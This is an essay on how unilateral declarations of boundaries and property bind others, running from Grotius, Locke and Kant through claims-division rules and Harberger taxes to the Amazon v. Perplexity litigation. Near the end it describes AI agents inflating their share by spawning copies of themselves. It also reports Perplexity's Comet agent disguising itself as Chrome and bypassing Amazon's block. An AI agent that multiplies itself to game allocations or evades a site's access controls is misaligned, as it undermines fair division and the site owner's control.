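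Grotius thinks this arrangement worked while people were few and lived simply. As herds grew and people took up separate crafts, sharing became inconvenient and they moved to permanent ownership. He insists they couldn't have done so "by the act of the mind alone", because other people would not have known what someone had decided to keep, and several might have wanted the same thing. He concludes that ownership must have come from agreement. The agreement was express when people divided the land among themselves, and tacit when everyone accepted that whoever occupied a thing should keep it.

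Announcing a claim removes only the first of these obstacles, since a neighbour who hears it may still want the same strips.

The tacit agreement is the weak part of this account. In passages that Pomona College (2015) reproduces, the English royalist Robert Filmer doubted that everyone in the world had ever agreed at one moment to give up common ownership. He also asked why such an agreement would bind their children, whose equal share in the common stock did not come from their parents. Grotius does not need a single moment of agreement, because he says only that it is natural to suppose people agreed. But then someone who objects today is told that he, or his ancestors, must have consented.

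Grotius leaves the objector some protection. He thinks the founders would have wanted to depart as little as possible from natural fairness, so the old common right revives in extreme need. When a ship runs short of food, everyone's private stock goes into the common supply. People may also pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading. Someone in need must first try asking the owner or a magistrate, may not take from a person who is equally desperate, and must repay the owner if possible.

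### A bare act among equals

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, in *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), also derived property from agreements. He argued that some intelligent being has to impose rights and duties, because they are not physical features of the world. In his view, God has commanded everyone to leave other people's lives and bodies alone, but has laid down no rule about who owns which field. People are naturally equal, so no one has the authority to lay down such a rule for the rest. Pufendorf called seizing a field a "bare corporal Act" and could not see how it could take away anyone else's rights without their consent.

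He applies this even to things people are about to use. Before any agreement, a man who had set aside a pile of acorns for supper would have had no grounds to complain if someone else ate them first. In his chapter on promises, Pufendorf denies that a bare assertion binds even the speaker. A farmer who says he intends to lend you his plough has not yet bound himself, let alone anyone else.

Pufendorf's principle seems to rule out too much. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing gives every approaching driver a duty to brake, and nobody asks the drivers to consent. Pufendorf could answer that drivers already had a duty not to run people over, and that the pedestrian changed only what this duty requires. But someone who takes a field might likewise argue that taking it changes only what an existing duty requires of everyone else.

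### Acorns and oaks

The English philosopher John Locke, in the *Second Treatise* (1689), argues in much this way that people can acquire property without anyone's agreement. His argument has four steps:

1. The earth belongs to everyone in common, but each person owns their own body and labour.
2. Someone who takes a thing out of its natural state, for example by picking up an acorn, joins their labour to it.
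3. Nobody else has a right to that labour, so nobody else has a right to the thing it has become part of.
4. The thing therefore belongs to the person who laboured on it, at least where there is enough, and as good, left for others.

If this argument works, the person gathering acorns imposes no new duty on anyone, because everyone already had to respect his labour, which is now in the acorns.

Locke also argues that requiring consent would be absurd. He asks whether the acorns a man ate became his when he digested them, ate them, boiled them, brought them home or picked them up. Locke says that if picking them up didn't make them his, nothing later could, and that if he had needed the consent of all mankind, he would have starved with plenty of food around him. As Liberty Fund (2013) explains the argument, if everyone jointly owned the earth, nobody could use any of it without universal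 consent. Nobody will ever obtain that, so morality would require everyone to starve. Since morality can't require this, people do not jointly own the earth in that sense. Locke argues in the *First Treatise* that morality can't require it because God gave people a strong desire to preserve themselves, which shows that he meant them to use what they need to survive.

This argument shows that people may eat acorns without asking the whole world, but not that they can own an oak. Grotius's spectators use their seats without owning them. In 1754 the English clergyman Thomas Rutherforth pointed out that a hungry man can likewise eat from the common stock as one of the people entitled to use it. Pufendorf describes an arrangement in which the acorns belong to whoever gathers them and the oak belongs to nobody. The threat of starvation doesn't count against tacit consent either, because nobody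 has to wait for tacit consent.

Locke needs the argument from labour to extend ownership from the acorn to the tree and the field, but the argument has several gaps. Nozick asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or merely loses the juice. Even where labour clearly earns something, the argument doesn't show how much. If the western neighbour ploughs the first strip and the seventh, it doesn't settle whether she also owns the five in between. Locke also counts the turf that his servant cuts as his own, although the labour was the servant's, so some rule about employment must already determine whose labour counts.

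Locke sets two main limits on what people may take. They must leave enough, and as good, for others, and they must not take more than they can use before it spoils. A hunter whose venison rots has taken his neighbours' share. Money loosens the second limit, because gold doesn't rot and a farmer can sell what he can't eat. But Locke says people gave money its value by tacit agreement, so his theory relies on consent after all once holdings become large. He also says that no one may enclose land that English law leaves common without the other commoners' consent.

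The first limit causes more trouble in the meadow. Locke compares taking land in an empty world to drinking from a river, which leaves plenty for everyone else. With only ten strips, a neighbour who takes seven does not leave "enough, and as good" for the other. Taking five each would pass the test until a third family arrived and found nothing left. Nozick noticed that this would invalidate the earlier claims in turn. The second family's claim was invalid because it left too little for the third, and the first family's claim was invalid because it left the second with nothing it could validly take.

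Locke might reply that farming makes up for the loss. He estimates that ten cultivated acres produce as much as a hundred wild ones, so someone who encloses ten in effect gives ninety acres to mankind. The third family gains from this only if the others sell them food at a price they can afford. Locke's theory is most convincing where land is abundant, but people need boundaries least there.

### Provisional ownership

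Immanuel Kant stated the difficulty with extensions precisely in his *Doctrine of Right* (1797). He argued that anyone who declares, by word or deed, that a thing is theirs is telling everyone else to leave it alone, and so imposes a duty on them that they would not otherwise have.

Kant distinguishes holding a thing from owning it. If you pull an apple out of my hand, you wrong me by interfering with my body. I own the apple only if you would also wrong me by taking it after I had put it down and walked away. Nothing physical connects me to it then, so the connection has to come from a rule.

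Kant then asks who could make the rule. He argues that ownership must be possible, because a law that kept usable things ownerless for ever would restrict freedom without protecting anyone's freedom. But other people are as free as I am, so my will alone can't be a law for them. Only a will that unites everyone's can bind everyone, and people have such a will only when they live under a common public authority. Until then, ownership is provisional. The first person to occupy a field may keep others off it in the expectation that such an authority will confirm the claim. They may also compel anyone who disputes the claim to join them in setting up that authority.

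Kant rejects Locke's argument from labour. He says that working a field is only a sign that someone has taken it, and that other signs take less effort. In his view, anyone who thinks the work itself creates the right is imagining that the field could owe something to the person who ploughed it, when only people can owe anything.

His principle also protects individuals against majorities. If everyone else told a person to give up a possession, their will would still be one-sided and have no more authority than that person's own. So the district couldn't take the eastern neighbour's land just by announcing, even unanimously, that he had lost it.

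*Force and Freedom* (Ripstein, 2009) treats the problem of one-sided choice as the most general of Kant's arguments for political authority. Somebody has to formulate, apply and enforce every law, and each time that person makes a choice for others. A judge who draws the line after the fifth strip is also only one person, but in Kant's theory she can bind both neighbours because she decides on behalf of everyone, which neither of them can do.

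Provisional ownership is the hardest part of the theory to defend. If the first occupier may use force to keep others out, one person's act already binds the others to some extent before any common authority exists. If the act binds nobody, it is hard to see what entitles the occupier to use force. Kant says reason grants a special permission before the state exists. This brings him close to Locke, except that Kant's permission has a time limit. A state doesn't fully solve the problem, because its citizens are still only one party in relation to the rest of the world. Kant accepts this and says acquisition will remain provisional until the original contract extends to the whole human race.

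### Moving the authority into a rule

A more recent defence of one-sided acquisition gives the act itself a smaller role. In *What counts as original appropriation?*, the philosopher Bas van der Vossen (2009) points out that a theory of property has to justify ownership in general and also settle who owns what. He agrees with the critics that no act could justify ownership in general. If picking an apple had a special power to create rights, it would be a mystery why the same act has no such power when someone else performs it later. But if there is a good general case for property, such as that it encourages productive use, acts of taking need only settle who owns what.

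The general case for property also helps identify which acts should count as acquiring it. If property exists to encourage productive use, starting to use something productively is a natural way to acquire it, but a different act may be more suitable if property exists to give people control over things they care about. Either way, van der Vossen thinks the act should make it clear to others that the thing now has an owner. He doesn't want to leave everything to convention, because conventions normally arise from people performing these acts, and the first takers would have had none to follow. He allows that a little dance around an object could be enough if there were a known convention for it and the wider theory permitted it.

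In later work, van der Vossen answers Pufendorf and Kant much as one might defend the pedestrian. He argues that people have a standing duty to respect whatever others acquire in the right way. Someone who takes an unowned field therefore changes the facts to which that duty applies, rather than making a law for others.

This is a good answer to the charge that nobody can bind their equals by acting alone. But the authority it describes comes from a general rule rather than from the act itself, so it doesn't help someone who has only made an announcement. People can also accept the rule and disagree about what it gives them, as at Hume's city gate. If the western neighbour drains one strip of the meadow, they could disagree about whether she has begun to use that strip or the whole meadow.

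### The chase and the capture

Judges have had to decide which acts are enough to claim something. In *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case of 1805, Post was hunting a fox with his hounds on waste and uninhabited ground. Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it away. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Pierson v. Post, 1805*, Post's lawyer argued that hot pursuit made the fox his, and Pierson's lawyer argued that only physical possession could.

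Locke would have sided with Post, since he gives a hare to whoever is pursuing it. The court in *Pierson v. Post* sided with Pierson, though it did not require a hunter to have the animal in his hands. Under Judge Daniel Tompkins's test, a hunter also possesses an animal if he has mortally wounded it and keeps up the chase, or if he has caught it in a net from which it cannot escape. He has then shown an unmistakable intention to take the animal and has brought it under his control. Tompkins feared that a looser rule would cause "quarrels and litigation", whereas Locke had thought his own rule left no room for quarrel.

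Judge Brockholst Livingston dissented. He thought the question should have gone to a panel of sportsmen, who would quickly have found for Post. The two judges disagreed about whether to follow hunters or legal treatises, but neither suggested that Post could have made the fox his just by saying it was.

The legal scholar Carol Rose argues in *Possession as the Origin of Property* (1985) that possession is a kind of statement. People possess a thing by telling others, through clear acts, that it is theirs and by continuing to do so. The law rewards clear claims because they reduce disputes and make trade easier. In one of her examples, an 1870 case, a man had repaired a fence across the neck of a San Francisco peninsula and used the land as pasture. The court left it to a jury to decide whether this had given the public enough notice that he had taken the land.

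A claim works only if its audience understands the symbols used to make it. A fence across a neck of land, which means a good deal to people who keep cattle, may mean nothing to others. Rose observes that American courts overlooked Indigenous possession partly because they looked for the signs that farmers and traders would use.

Rose's account explains how people learn of a claim better than it explains why they should respect it. For example, a thief can clearly claim someone else's bicycle by painting his name on it, but that doesn't oblige anyone to respect his claim.

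### An asteroid and a fishing ground

In 2000 an American named Gregory Nemitz registered a claim to the asteroid Eros on a website. When a NASA spacecraft landed there the following year, he billed the agency $20 for a century of parking at 20 cents a year. NASA refused to pay, and he sued. In *Nemitz v. United States* (2004), a federal court in Nevada dismissed the case because he had not shown that he owned the asteroid. The court held that neither the Outer Space Treaty, which the United States had ratified, nor the country's failure to ratify the later Moon Agreement gave him a property right in it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2005.

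Nemitz stated his claim clearly and NASA understood it. He never had any control over Eros, so he would also have failed Tompkins's test. But even a much more impressive act would not have made Eros his without a rule that lets private people acquire asteroids, and he could not point to one.

States are more successful at declaring some boundaries. In 1935 Norway issued a decree reserving a belt of sea off its northern coast for Norwegian fishermen. It measured the belt from straight lines joining the outer points of the mainland, islands and rocks, instead of following the shore into every fjord. One of these lines was 44 miles long. This method brought more water inside the belt. After Norway seized some British trawlers, Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

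In the *Fisheries* case (1951), the court agreed with Norway that drawing such a line is necessarily a unilateral act, because only the coastal state is competent to do it. But it held that the line's validity for other states depends on international law. The line had to follow the general direction of the coast, and the waters behind it had to be closely linked to the land. The court could also consider local economic interests established by long use. It upheld Norway's method by ten votes to two and the lines themselves by eight to four. It also noted that Norway had applied its system openly for decades, and that Britain, which had a strong interest in those waters, had long failed to object.

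Grotius thought that nobody could own the sea, because it was large enough for everyone, it had no permanent boundaries, and nations that had not explored most of it could never have agreed how to divide it. As Liberty Fund explains his view, people can acquire an unowned thing only if they possess it and their uses of it conflict. By 1935 trawlers were competing for the same fish and states had charts on which to draw lines, but Norway still needed other states to accept a rule about which lines would count.

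### What gives a declaration its effect

These cases suggest that a declared extension binds other people only when a shared rule gives that kind of declaration binding force. Such a rule supported Norway's line but not Nemitz's claim. If these rules are always conventions, then declaration depends on convention and is not an alternative to it for setting boundaries.

The speaker may still have a choice to make. International law limited which lines Norway could draw but left the choice among them to Norway. Similarly, the district might have a custom that two households split a meadow equally and the older household chooses its end. The western neighbour can then settle who gets which end by saying "the west end", but she can't use the same power to claim seven strips.

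But a rule can bind people without being a convention. Van der Vossen's standing duty is supposed to be moral, so it would apply even to people who had never heard of it. Suppose a woman clears and plants a field in an empty valley, and a stranger with different customs arrives at harvest time. Unless he is starving, it seems wrong for him to take her crop, even though they share no convention about crops.

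Someone who thinks all property is conventional could reply that the stranger would be wrong to ruin her year's work, whether or not she owns anything. I might wrong you in the same way by kicking over a sandcastle you built on a public beach. This reply is less convincing if the stranger takes the crop carefully and puts it to good use, because the natural complaint is then that the crop was hers. So the woman seems to have some claim before there is any convention.

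But the stranger can't tell from that claim whether she also owns the slope where she gathers firewood, or whether the field will still be hers after she has left it fallow for three years. She could tell him where she thinks the line runs, but he could fairly answer that he has as much right to say. The case for convention is therefore much stronger for settling where a line runs than for settling whether someone has any claim at all.

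An AI system therefore needs to check that a person has the authority to extend a boundary before treating the extension as binding on others. If an employee announces that a shared folder is now private, the system needs to check whether the company lets that employee restrict it. Otherwise, anyone could lock out their colleagues by claiming the folder first.

### The claim to one's own body

The claim to one's own body is the strongest exception. Two castaways might meet on a beach with no common language or customs. If one reaches for the other's arm and she pulls it away, he ought to stop. It is hard to believe that this duty depends on their first developing a convention about arms.

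Even philosophers who deny that anyone can create property by acting alone make an exception for the body. Pufendorf holds that people's lives and bodies are their own by nature. Kant thinks everyone has a right to freedom from birth, without doing anything to acquire it. That is why it is wrong to wrench an apple from someone's hand, whoever owns the apple. The woman on the beach takes nothing from a common stock by refusing, because the man was never free to use her arm. She is telling him about a boundary that already exists.

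If this right did depend on convention, a slaveholding society could take it away, which is a good reason to think that it doesn't.

Someone who favours convention can accept all this and still ask where the body's boundary lies. The man on the beach breathes air that the woman has breathed out, and his voice moves her eardrums. If every physical effect on a body required permission, nobody could go near anyone else. So there has to be a threshold below which effects don't need permission, and the right itself doesn't seem to set it.

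English law uses custom to help set this threshold. In *Collins v Wilcock* (1984), Judge Robert Goff began from the principle that any touching, however slight, may amount to battery. He made an exception for contact that people generally accept in daily life, such as jostling in a busy street. The exception did not cover a police officer who had taken hold of a woman's arm to detain her without arresting her.

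What counts as part of the body can be just as hard to decide. Doctors removed John Moore's spleen to treat his leukaemia, and his physician used cells from it to develop a commercially valuable cell line without telling him. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court allowed him to sue over the lack of informed consent, but not on the ground that he still owned the cells. Another legal system could have agreed that he had the right to refuse the operation and still decided that the cells were his.

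Within such rules, people can adjust the boundary by what they say and do. Goff thought it acceptable to touch someone to get their attention, but suggested that continuing after the person had obviously ignored it might go too far. A passenger on a packed train can refuse a stranger's hand on her shoulder, even if she would have to put up with being jostled. But she can't clear a metre of floor by announcing that her body extends that far, because other people are standing there.

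## When declared boundaries conflict

People can clash over a boundary even when each has some authority to draw it. Suppose two neighbours have both grazed a meadow for years, so each has some standing to say where the line between them runs. The meadow has ten strips. One neighbour claims strips one to eight and the other claims strips five to ten, so they both claim strips five to eight.

The philosopher Hillel Steiner argues in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that a genuine set of rights can't contain such a clash. Everyone must be able to exercise their rights at the same time, a requirement Steiner calls compossibility. Rights to general kinds of activity easily fail this requirement. If she has a right to graze cattle in the meadow and he has a right to grow hay there, her cattle will eventually eat his hay. Steiner concludes that rights must work like titles to particular things at particular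 times. If she holds the sixth strip in odd years and he holds it in even years, neither can interfere with the other.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron disputed this requirement in *Rights in Conflict* (1989), arguing that rights will often clash if their purpose is to protect people's interests. On that view, two drowning swimmers can both have a right to be rescued even if the lifeguard can reach only one of them. Rights can also be compossible but unfair, as they would be if she owned all ten strips.

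Whichever view of rights is correct, an AI system has to decide what to do when declarations overlap. A robot that works for neither neighbour can obey both by staying off the four disputed strips, which then go to waste. A robot that belongs to one neighbour can't do that without giving up half of what she claims. Sometimes even doing nothing breaks a declaration. If two people share a recording of a conversation, and one declares that the system must delete it and the other that it must not, the system will break one of the declarations whatever it does. Nothing guarantees that independent declarations can all be satisfied together, because each person can make one without considering anyone else's.

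### What bargaining and evolution select

In the demand game, overlapping claims leave both neighbours with nothing, so they have a reason to adjust them. The mathematician John Nash worked out in two ways where they should end up.

In 1950 Nash listed four conditions for a reasonable bargain. It should waste nothing, treat people in identical positions alike, and not depend on the units used to measure each person's satisfaction. It should also stay the same if we remove options that nobody would have chosen. The only solution that meets all four conditions maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would have if talks failed. If neither neighbour has a fallback and all ten strips are worth the same, a five-five split gives a product of 25, a six-four split gives 24, and an eight-two split gives 16.

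In 1953 Nash reached the same answer by making the demand game slightly uncertain. Suppose the neighbours don't know exactly how much they can claim in total before a fight breaks out. Let P(x + y) be the probability that claims of x and y fit together, which falls as the total rises. She chooses x to make x·P(x + y) as large as possible, and he chooses y in the same way. At the best choices,

x = −P/P′ = y,

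where P′ is the rate at which P changes. Both face the same risk from claiming a little more, so whoever has less to lose keeps pushing until they have equal amounts at stake. As the uncertainty shrinks, their claims approach five each.

This result does not depend on the announcements of eight and six, but it depends strongly on power and need. If she has a second farm worth two strips to her, the Nash solution gives her six strips and him four. If neither has a fallback but he needs his first few strips so badly that the value of his share grows only as its square root, he gets 3.33 and she gets 6.67. He gets less because his desperation makes him cautious, and the Nash solution gives a smaller share to the more cautious party.

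Skyrms asked what would happen if people copied demands that had worked well instead of reasoning about what to demand. *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) describes 100,000 simulated populations dividing a cake of ten slices, each starting from a random mix of demands. About 62% ended with everyone asking for five slices. Another 27% ended with some people asking for four and others for six, 9% with a mix of three and seven, and 1.5% with a mix of two and eight.

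Equal division does even better when people tend to meet others who behave as they do. In a population where some people ask for four and others ask for six, people who ask for five can spread if more than about 13% of encounters are between people who ask for the same amount and the rest are random. But O'Connor's labels would undermine this advantage, and location can easily serve as a label because anyone can tell which neighbour lives on the western side.

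Nash and Skyrms explain which claims people are likely to settle on. A judge or an AI system often arrives after the neighbours have made their claims, here eight and six, and has to decide what each one gets.

### Three rules for eight and six

Economists call a formula for this a claims rule. They first studied such rules for bankruptcies, in which a company owes more than it has.

Proportional division gives everyone the same fraction of what they claimed. The claims total fourteen strips and only ten exist, so each neighbour gets ten-fourteenths of their claim, which is 5.71 strips for her and 4.29 for him. Bankruptcy courts generally pay creditors of the same rank this way.

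Equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. Here both claims exceed five, so each neighbour gets five strips. If he had claimed only three, he would have got three and she would have got seven.

The third rule, concede-and-divide, comes from the Talmud. Two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The first gets three-quarters and the second gets a quarter, because the second concedes the half he doesn't claim and they split the disputed half equally. In the meadow, he concedes strips one to four and she concedes strips nine and ten. They split the four disputed strips equally, which gives her six strips in total and him four. The resulting line runs along the stream, although the rule doesn't use the stream's location.

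Concede-and-divide fits boundaries unusually well because it leaves each person everything that nobody else has claimed. But all three rules assume that every claimant has some standing. If a woman and a stranger each claim all of her diary, every rule gives each of them half. The same would happen if someone drew a boundary around another person, as in Lakin's objection to declared boundaries. So somebody has to reject baseless claims before applying any of these rules, and that takes authority that a bare declaration lacks.

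### Claiming more and posing as more people

If she raises her claim from eight strips to all ten, her proportional share rises to 6.25. Under concede-and-divide, she no longer concedes anything and six strips are in dispute, so her share rises to seven. Under equal awards, she still gets five.

With two claimants, concede-and-divide gives her

(10 + her claim − his claim)/2,

as long as neither claims more than the whole meadow. She therefore gains half a strip for every extra strip she claims. The rule ignores anything above ten, so seven strips is the most she can get while he claims six. Proportional division has no such ceiling unless somebody adds one. By claiming 54 strips in a ten-strip meadow, she would get nine of them.

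He can exaggerate too. If both neighbours claim the whole meadow, all three rules give them five each, and nobody can tell from the declarations what either of them wanted.

She could instead leave her total claim at ten but pose as two people claiming five strips each. The equal awards rule would then divide the meadow among three claimants at 3.33 strips each, giving her a total of 6.67. Proportional division would still give her 6.25.

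To apply concede-and-divide to three people, we need the extension that the game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler published in 1985. They showed that there is exactly one way to divide the total so that every pair of claimants splits its combined award by concede-and-divide. With claims of five, five and six, the awards are three, three and four. For example, the claimants of five and six have seven strips between them. The first concedes two, the second concedes one, and they split the remaining four equally, so they get three and four. By posing as two people, she has reduced her total from seven strips to six.

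| Rule | She claims 8 | She claims 10 | She claims 10 as two people | She claims 10 as nine people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5.71 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Equal awards | 5 | 5 | 6.67 | 9 |
| Concede-and-divide | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The table shows her total when the eastern neighbour claims six strips throughout. Under concede-and-divide, whether splitting helps depends on how scarce the land is, so the lack of gain in the last row does not hold generally. If three neighbours each claim the whole meadow, each gets 3.33 strips. If one of them poses as two people claiming five each, that neighbour gets five strips in total. When land is less scarce, two real people can instead gain by posing as one.

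### Why no rule resists both

Barry O'Neill showed in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1982) that, given some further conditions, proportional division is the only rule under which nobody can gain by splitting a claim or merging with someone else. Youngsub Chun (1988) and María-Angeles de Frutos (1999) published related results, and Biung-Ghi Ju, Eiichi Miyagawa and Toyotaka Sakai (2007) extended this work to a wider class of division problems.

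The core of the argument is short enough to follow in the meadow:

1. Let her replace her claim to eight strips with eight claims to one strip each. If her total changed, she would gain either by splitting her claim or by merging the eight claims back together, so it must stay the same.
2. Let him replace his claim to six strips with six claims to one strip each. His total must stay the same too.
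3. There are now fourteen identical claims to ten strips. A rule that treats identical claims alike must award ten-fourteenths of a strip to each.
4. Eight of these claims are hers, so she gets 5.71 strips, which is her proportional share.

Yves Sprumont (1991) considered people who each have an ideal amount and like their share less the further it is from that amount in either direction. Under equal awards, with a similar rule for when people together want less than is available, nobody can gain by exaggerating or otherwise misstating their ideal. Sprumont proved that no other rule achieves this while wasting nothing and treating everyone alike.

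Sprumont's assumption fits a neighbour who wants three strips and would find a fourth a nuisance. It doesn't fit one who needs only three but would be glad of more, since he can claim five under equal awards and get five. The rule stops people from gaining by claiming more than an equal share, but they can still gain by exaggerating their needs up to that share.

Among rules that treat identical claims alike, only proportional division makes splitting and merging claims pointless, but it always rewards a bigger claim. No such rule can therefore resist both kinds of manipulation, and designers have to decide which kind they can control by other means. A bankruptcy court can ask for the loan agreement, so creditors find it hard to inflate their claims and proportional division works well. A village can't check how many strips a family regards as its own, but everyone knows how many families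 there are, so equal awards would be safer.

### Claimants that can copy themselves

An AI agent may be able to create more claimants as easily as it can make a larger claim. A person would need eight accomplices or a great many false papers to pose as nine people in the meadow. A software agent can start eight copies of itself in a few seconds, and under equal awards the agent and its copies would together get nine of the ten strips. With 99 copies, they would get 9.9. In neither case would their claims total more than ten strips.

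Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur showed that a large network can't in practice prevent it unless a central authority vouches for participants' identities. So even counting claimants may need something like the common authority that Kant thought property required.

Such an authority would also have to decide when two copies are one agent. Asking the copies wouldn't help much, since Hao and Ho were able to change a model's answer by training it. The copies may have separate tasks and needs, in which case treating them as one would be unfair to eight of them. For now, most agents act for a person or a company, so designers can avoid this question by counting those people and companies instead. A family with a thousand shopping agents would then have one family's claim. This approach would stop working if AI systems ever held claims of their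 own.

### First come, first served

Another way to settle overlaps is to give priority to whoever declared first. If she speaks first and claims eight strips, he can claim only the two that are left. Every later claim has to fit around the earlier ones, so the boundaries can all be respected at once. Splitting doesn't gain her anything either, because the rule depends on who spoke first, not on how many people spoke.

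But this rule rewards exaggeration more than any of the others do. If she speaks first, she may as well claim all ten strips, and so everyone tries to be first. On 22 April 1889, about 50,000 people lined up at the edge of land in Oklahoma that the United States government had obtained from the Creek and Seminole nations, and at noon they raced to stake out plots. Some, who became known as Sooners, had already slipped across the line and hidden near the best plots.

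People racing to be first can together spend much of what the prize is worth. In the economist Gordon Tullock's standard model of such contests, each racer's chance of winning is their share of the total spending. Suppose the meadow is worth 10 and two neighbours spend x and y on being first. The neighbour who spends x has an expected gain of 10x/(x + y) − x. When each spends the best amount given what the other spends, each spends 2.5, so together they spend half the meadow's value. With ten identical racers, the total rises to 9.

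Settlers in Oklahoma had to travel to the land they claimed and stake it out. Declaring a claim requires neither, so an AI system that runs continuously could register claims to every unclaimed thing it had heard of before most people knew there was anything to register. People not yet born would also be too late to claim any of it.

Lawmakers can slow such races by requiring more than a declaration. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, settlers normally had to live on their land and farm it for five years before they owned it. This discouraged people from claiming more than they could use, much as Locke would have wanted, but it also moved the rule from declaration back towards possession.

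### Making owners pay for what they declare

All these problems arise because declaring a boundary is free. In the early 1960s, the economist Arnold Harberger proposed a way to charge for declarations, to curb tax evasion in Latin America. Each owner would publicly declare what their property was worth, pay tax on that figure, and have to sell to anyone who offered, say, 20% more. Owners would risk losing their property if they declared too little and would pay too much tax if they declared too much.

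Denmark had done something similar with ships entering the Baltic. Captains stated the value of their cargo and paid a toll on it, and the Crown had the right to buy the cargo at the stated price.

Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, a lawyer and an economist, expanded the idea in *Radical Markets* (2018). They would apply such a tax to most kinds of property and require owners to sell at exactly the declared price. To see how it works, suppose that the western neighbour holds the four disputed strips, which are worth $10,000 to her. Each year there is a 10% chance that a buyer turns up, and the most that buyer would pay is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $20,000. If she declares a price p and the tax rate is t, her expected gain for the year is

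0.1 × (1 − p/20,000) × (p − 10,000) − tp.

The first part is her expected gain from a sale above her own valuation, and the second is the tax. Her best declaration is p = 10,000 × (1.5 − 10t).

| Tax rate | What she declares | Tax she pays in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $15,000 | $0 |
| 2% | $13,000 | $260 |
| 5% | $10,000 | $500 |
| 7% | $8,000 | $560 |

With no tax, she asks for far more than the strips are worth to her. If the eastern neighbour values them at $12,000, he can't afford her price, although the strips are worth more to him than to her. With a 5% tax, she does best by declaring their true value to her, and he can buy them for $10,000. The 5% rate works because it equals the yearly chance that somebody would buy at her true valuation, which is 10% times one half. At 7%, she declares less than the strips are worth to her and accepts a greater risk of losing them.

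This tax handles both of the manipulations that defeated the claims rules. If she claims eight strips instead of six, she pays tax on two more strips. If she poses as nine people, the nine of them owe the same tax between them as she would have owed alone. The theorem about splitting doesn't stand in the way, because it concerns claims that cost nothing to make. (Copies could still cause trouble at the other end. Posner and Weyl would return much of the revenue to the public in equal payments, and an agent that could pass for a thousand people would collect a thousand payments.)

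The main objection is that the strips go to whoever will pay most, who is often the richest person. A poor family may need its only field more than a rich neighbour does and still be unable to declare a price that keeps the neighbour out. Owners would also lose the security that Hume thought property was for. Critch wanted boundaries to guarantee people a home they could fall back on, which is impossible if a stranger can buy that home at any time.

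Some of this is tolerable for land, because one field can often replace another and money makes up for much of the loss, but a body has no substitute. If a woman had to name a price at which anyone could buy her kidney, she might say $10 million to be safe, and a 5% tax would then cost her $500,000 a year. A poorer woman would have to name a lower price and risk having to sell. Each woman's right to refuse would depend on how much tax she could afford to pay. Posner and Weyl speculate about extending their scheme to people's labour, and acknowledge that it might strike people as a kind of slavery. Diaries, medical records and private conversations are more like kidneys than fields, because they are hard to replace or compensate for.

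### The shopper, the store and the agent

The lawsuit *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns overlapping boundaries that can't be reconciled by giving each party part of the overlap. Perplexity, an American AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. The customers had invited the assistant in, but Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it out.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), set the company's boundary around its whole store, including customers' accounts. Agents there had to identify themselves and respect Amazon's decisions about what they could do. According to the letter, Perplexity disguised its Comet agent as Google's Chrome browser and, within 24 hours, bypassed a block Amazon put up in August 2025. Kaba also argued that the agent might miss the best prices and that it put customers' data at risk. Amazon sued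 in November, arguing that trespassing with code is as unlawful as trespassing with a lockpick (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Perplexity replied that it was acting for the customer, who was entitled to choose a helper. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the company compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Perplexity argued that if Amazon's permission were also necessary, any platform could shut out agents that its own users wanted. Amazon also had advertising revenue at stake, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. It earned roughly $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and Perplexity told the court that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the advertisements. Both companies had reasons for their positions that had little to do with protecting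 shoppers.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Search Engine Journal quotes her finding of strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on an earlier case in which Facebook sued Power Ventures. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* explains that the court in that case held that users' consent was not enough once the site's owner had expressly withdrawn permission. Under this approach, both boundaries can be respected because an agent may enter only if the customer and Amazon both agree. This gives each of them a veto, which only Amazon was using in this case.

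The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June hearing that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

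On 4 August the court threw out the injunction without choosing between the customer's boundary and Amazon's. The main federal law against hacking punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's opinion that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges explained that the assistant sends pictures of the customer's screen to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, and that the customer's own browser does all the communicating with Amazon. They concluded that the customer, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the law, ordinary people who used an AI browser could become criminals.

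This is a causal answer to a question about permission. It resembles Critch's attempt to find boundaries by following flows of information, and it has a similar weakness, because the result depends on details that the people involved may hardly notice. An assistant that contacted Amazon directly from Perplexity's computers could buy the same toaster for the same customer, but Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that such direct communication, or greater control by the AI company, might lead a court to decide the other way. The court was also ruling only on who was likely to win, given the evidence so far.

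Amazon asked the court to reconsider its decision, arguing that website owners are entitled, and best placed, to guard against what agents may do inside their systems (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

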